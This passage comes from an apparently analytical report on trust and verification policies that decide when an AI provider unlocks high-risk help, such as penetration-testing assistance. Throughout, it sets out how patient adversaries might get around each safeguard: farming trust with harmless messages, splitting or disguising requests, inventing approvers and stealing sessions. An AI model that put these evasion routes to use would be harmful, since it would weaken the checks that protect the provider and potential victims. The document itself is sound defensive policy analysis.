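Reaching 0.95 takes 73 outcomes, compared with 18 under the plain formula. More importantly, trust changes only when someone outside the system has judged an outcome, so ordinary conversation would earn a user no trust. For an AI provider, a suitable outcome might be a client confirming that a security test was authorised. Such confirmations are hard to fake, but an honest tester with two clients a month would need about three years to collect 73.

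Where users rate one another, decay can help attackers. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) simulated attacks with many false identities on three years of real forum data. The attacker gained least when old feedback didn't fade, because fading gave more weight to recent feedback and the attacker could add new identities every week. Discounting reputation that depended on a single connection worked much better. An AI provider that does its own scoring has no such ratings to manipulate, but it should still check whether decay makes a fresh account more attractive to attackers than an old one.

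### Limits on what trust can open

Trust can be limited to the subject in which it was earned. Jlassi and colleagues allow no exceptions, so an agent they trust in coding starts from neutral in medicine. A patient adversary would respond by building trust in the target field from the first day. Someone who wants help breaking into a network was probably going to ask about networks anyway, so the rule hinders them little. It hinders a thief who steals a chemist's account to get help with malware much more, because the trust the chemist earned doesn't carry over.

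Requiring users to earn trust separately in each field burdens honest people whose work crosses fields. If each field required 73 outcomes, a researcher in three fields would need 219. In the Liverpool experiment on synthetic users, trusted users got almost no sensitive answers outside their own field, which is evidence that a system can enforce a boundary between fields. The claim that this boundary would reduce harm from patient adversaries rests on reasoning.

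A cap limits how much help a user can unlock through a history of good behaviour. Anything above it requires credentials or proof of a particular project. An adversary would stop building history at the cap and either look for those documents or settle for the help below it. In the earlier example, an attacker spent $2,640 on 22 accounts for a 90% chance of help worth $10,000. If a cap reduced the value of that help to $2,000, the attacker would receive $1,800 worth on average and lose money by waiting.

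The cap is hardest on people who have a good record but no formal credentials, including professionals in countries whose registries the provider can't check. The main argument for it is that adversaries can't gain access by waiting if a clean history doesn't unlock it. The vetted programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic may already work much like this, as neither company lists a clean history among the factors it considers.

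A provider can refuse some categories of request whatever the user's trust score, as in the zero-trust zone that Hu and colleagues proposed but did not test. A stricter provider could also stop human reviewers from making exceptions. Building trust would then not help an adversary get assistance in those categories, provided that the system recognises the request. The adversary would instead try to disguise the request, split it into harmless-looking parts or use another company's model. The few specialists with a real need, such as vaccine developers, would have to get help through a separate arrangement or do without.

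### Checks when someone makes a dangerous request

Re-verification is most useful right before a high-stakes answer. Asking for the owner's physical security key can expose an account thief but not an infiltrator or an insider who has changed sides, so the check should also cover the purpose of the request. A provider could ask which client the work is for and confirm the work with that client.

How much time honest users lose depends on how often they are checked. If a check takes two minutes, a security tester who makes 30 high-risk requests a day would lose an hour by verifying each one. Checking once per project would take only two minutes, but a thief who took over the account halfway through would have open access. A reasonable compromise is to check the purpose once per project and ask for a quick touch of the key at the start of each session. This suggestion is based on how session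 theft works and on the insider cases, not on a trial with AI accounts.

Delaying the answer does little by itself, because someone who has waited six months can wait another day. A delay is useful if something happens during it, such as the account's real owner seeing an alert or a reviewer reading the request. It might also give an angry employee time to reconsider, though that is speculation. Delays most hurt people responding to an attack in progress, who may need an answer within minutes. If the provider exempts emergencies, adversaries will claim to have one, so urgent requests should go to a person instead of skipping the check.

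Requiring a second person's approval forces an adversary to find or invent an accomplice. If one member in 1,000 were hostile and the provider chose approvers at random, the requester and approver would both be hostile in only one case in a million. But real accomplices choose each other. The ransomware negotiators worked together, and the XZ attacker apparently invented supporters, so the requester shouldn't pick the approver.

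The approver should also confirm a fact, such as a signed contract, rather than the requester's character. Five colleagues and supervisors spoke well of Ana Montes while she was spying. Honest people who work alone have no colleague to ask, and some clients won't want a third person to know about a test. The historical cases support the design of this check, but its effect on AI misuse is only inferred.

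In random audits, a reviewer examines some high-risk requests whether or not anything looks suspicious. If 10% of these requests are audited, an adversary who makes one request has a 10% chance of being reviewed, while one who needs seven has a 52% chance that a reviewer sees at least one of them. The adversary's best response is to ask for everything at once, which makes the request easier for a detector to recognise.

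Audits usually happen after the system has answered, so they can't prevent the first misuse, and they expose the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. But they let the provider estimate how much misuse its detectors miss. They could also supply outcomes that reviewers have judged, which are a much better basis for trust than a count of messages that raised no flags. These advantages follow from how random sampling works, assuming that reviewers can recognise misuse.

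### One account from sign-up to a high-risk request

The security account in the opening example can show how these rules might fit together. The numbers are illustrative.

On the first day, the researcher gets the same ordinary help as everyone else. They then apply for security access with an identity document, proof of employment and a hardware key. A reviewer bases the decision on that evidence before looking at any conversations, and any approval covers only network security.

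The account earns at most one credit per working day and keeps 90% of its credits overnight. After 16 working days its score reaches 0.90, which unlocks help of intermediate risk, such as code that demonstrates a published flaw on a test machine. The account can't unlock anything above this level. Six months later the score is 0.917, and the account's 1,300 harmless messages have unlocked nothing more since the fourth week. If the researcher takes a holiday, a new identity check restores the old score, which would otherwise take 12 days to rebuild.

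A suspicious message goes to a reviewer and doesn't lower the score by itself. Confirmed misuse has a weight of 25, which fades by 1% each working day. It would cut the score to just under 0.30 and keep it below 0.90 for 470 working days, or nearly two years. The researcher can see the finding and appeal, and a successful appeal removes it completely.

In the seventh month, the researcher asks for help getting into a company's network. The system classes this request as high-risk and does not use the score. It requires the researcher to touch the hardware key and give the client's name, the systems to be tested and the dates. A reviewer contacts the client at an address the provider found independently and asks whether it agreed to the test. Meanwhile, the provider alerts the account's owner on every registered device, and the model continues to help with defensive work.

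Once the client confirms, the model helps with the named systems until the agreed end date. The provider later audits one project in ten. If the researcher is working under a company's public bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws, the published rules can replace the client's reply.

A thief with a copied session would fail the hardware key check unless they could trick the owner into touching the key. An infiltrator with a real security job but no client would pass that check but fail the next one, which verifies the client. An accomplice could pose as the client, so the reviewer also has to check that the company exists and owns the systems it has named.

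The policy is weakest against an infiltrator or turned insider who has a genuine contract. The client confirms the test, the model helps, and the person can later use the same method on another target. Restricting the help to named systems reduces this risk only if the model's tools can check which system they are attacking, and even then the person still knows the technique.

An honest researcher with two projects a month might spend 40 minutes a month on paperwork, and each project could wait a day for the client's reply. That is tolerable for tests planned weeks ahead. Emergency work would need a reviewer on duty day and night. A large provider could probably afford that for a small tier, but a small provider might not be able to.

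| Policy | Likely response of a patient adversary | Main cost to honest users | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust decay | Keeps sending harmless messages | Lost access after a break or light use | Arithmetic; simulations without a patient adversary |
| Offences fade more slowly than credit | Commits no visible offence before the one that matters | Long penalties for false flags | Arithmetic; simulations of on-off attacks |
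| Trust limited to one domain | Chooses the right field from the start | Extra work for people who cross fields | Tests with synthetic users; otherwise reasoning |
| Cap on what history unlocks | Seeks credentials or settles for less | Exclusion of people without formal credentials | Arithmetic and reasoning |
| Closed categories | Disguises or splits the request, or goes elsewhere | No help for a few legitimate specialists | Reasoning |
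| Re-verification | Passes with their own identity and invents a purpose | Interruptions and paperwork | Reasoning from theft and insider cases |
| Delay | Waits | Slow help in emergencies | Reasoning |
| Second person's approval | Recruits or invents an accomplice | Difficulty for people who work alone; less confidentiality | Reasoning from insider cases |
| Random audits | Asks once and accepts the risk | Loss of privacy | Arithmetic and reasoning |
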